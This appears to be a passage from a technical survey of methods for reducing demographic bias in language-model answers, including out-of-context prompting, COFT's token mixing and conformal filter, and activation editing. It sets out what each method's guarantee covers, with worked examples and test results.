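Cotta and Maddison prove that an ideal version of the procedure satisfies stratified invariance. The proof assumes that the text and $S$ together reveal the attribute exactly, and that the rewriting produces what the text would have been if the person had had the other attribute. They call the second assumption their strongest, since training data rarely contain both versions of the same person's text. The same problem makes the causal test of fairness difficult. In most of their tasks the software also had to guess $S$, so there the theorem covers strata based on the guesses, not the true values.

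In tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B, the procedure reduced bias in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model. The best instruction to be fair reduced it in 14, and step-by-step reasoning in 13. Predictive performance changed little on average, and the largest loss was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, each estimate of bias used only 200 examples, split across two strata and two groups. Each comparison therefore involved about 50 people per group, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of 10 points. The consistency across the 27 combinations is stronger evidence than any single result.

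### Controlling each token

COFT, which runs each prompt alongside a masked copy, acts while the model is writing. Fayyazi and colleagues first mix the scores that the model gives to each possible next token under the two versions:

$$\hat{z} = (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,z_{\text{masked}}$$

Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.95 for Emily, 0.85 for Lakisha and 0.90 with the name masked. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, close to the value the researchers chose, the probabilities for Emily and Lakisha become 0.924 and 0.882, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 4. The gap in log-odds shrinks by exactly 60 percent, because the masked prompt contributes the same amount to both answers. This holds in any context if the two masked prompts are identical. They may differ, because the software inserts one mask for each token it removes, and "Lakisha" may contain more tokens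 than "Emily".

COFT then filters the possible tokens using *conformal prediction*. The researchers take texts for which they know the correct next token and measure how plausible that token is under both the mixed and the masked probabilities. They use these measurements to set a cutoff, and COFT admits only tokens that meet it. With 99 calibration cases, the correct token in a new case is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks in plausibility. If the cutoff excludes only the lowest ten ranks, COFT will admit the correct token 90 percent of the time.

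That argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy it. An employer who adds a company description after calibration breaks it, as does a developer who calibrates on text the model wrote without COFT.

The guarantee is also *marginal*, meaning it holds on average over all cases, not for each kind of case. The software could admit the correct token 98 percent of the time for nine tenths of prompts and only 18 percent of the time for the rest, and still average 90 percent. The guarantee does not cover whole answers either. With a 10 percent error rate per token, the chance of at least one error could reach 100 percent after ten tokens. To be 95 percent sure of a 256-token answer, the developer would have to reduce the error rate to about 0.02 percent per token.

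A more basic problem is that "correct" here means the token that came next in the text, which could be a stereotype. The filter can also widen a fairness gap. In the example above, the mixed probability of "no" is 0.076 for Emily and 0.118 for Lakisha, and the masked probability is 0.10. With a cutoff of 0.09, the software would remove "no" for Emily but keep it for Lakisha. Emily would always be accepted and Lakisha would be accepted 88 percent of the time, a gap of 12 points, which is larger than the original gap.

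COFT performed better in tests than this example might suggest. For Llama-2-13B, it reduced the share of biased answers on one benchmark from 27 to 14 percent and the gap on a set of hiring data from 18.4 to 11.8 points, with almost no loss in mathematics or general reasoning. When the researchers tested the parts separately and together, the average bias score was 0.149 with mixing alone, 0.171 with the filter alone and 0.129 with both. Mixing therefore reduced bias more than the filter did, but the 90 percent guarantee doesn't cover it.

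### Measured and proved generalization

A method can work on data unlike the data used to build it and still have no proof that it will keep working. Even when a method has a proof, the proof may cover something other than the fairness of its answers.

| Method | What is proved | Inputs covered by the proof | What tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation editing | Equal position along one direction | Any | Gaps below 2.5 points on real résumés |
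| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | No limit on unfairness | None | Better free-text ratings, but more bias than the starting model |
| Limit on fine-tuning | Largest possible growth of the gap | Prompts with a known starting gap and divergence | Less bias when a fairer reward model chose the answers |
| Out-of-context prompting | Equal distributions within strata | Any, if the rewriting is exact | Less bias in 23 of 27 combinations |
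| COFT's filter | Correct token admitted at a stated average rate | Cases exchangeable with the calibration data | Less bias on six benchmarks, together with mixing |

Activation editing has the best measured result for hiring, because directions derived from short synthetic prompts still worked on real résumés in a much richer context. But Karvonen and Marks chose the companies and instructions themselves instead of drawing them at random from a stated distribution, so their results can't support a certificate for other employers.

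An employer could get a certified limit for its own use of the model by applying the edit and then testing the edited model on a fresh random sample of its prompts. The edit would make a good result more likely, but the limit would come from the test.
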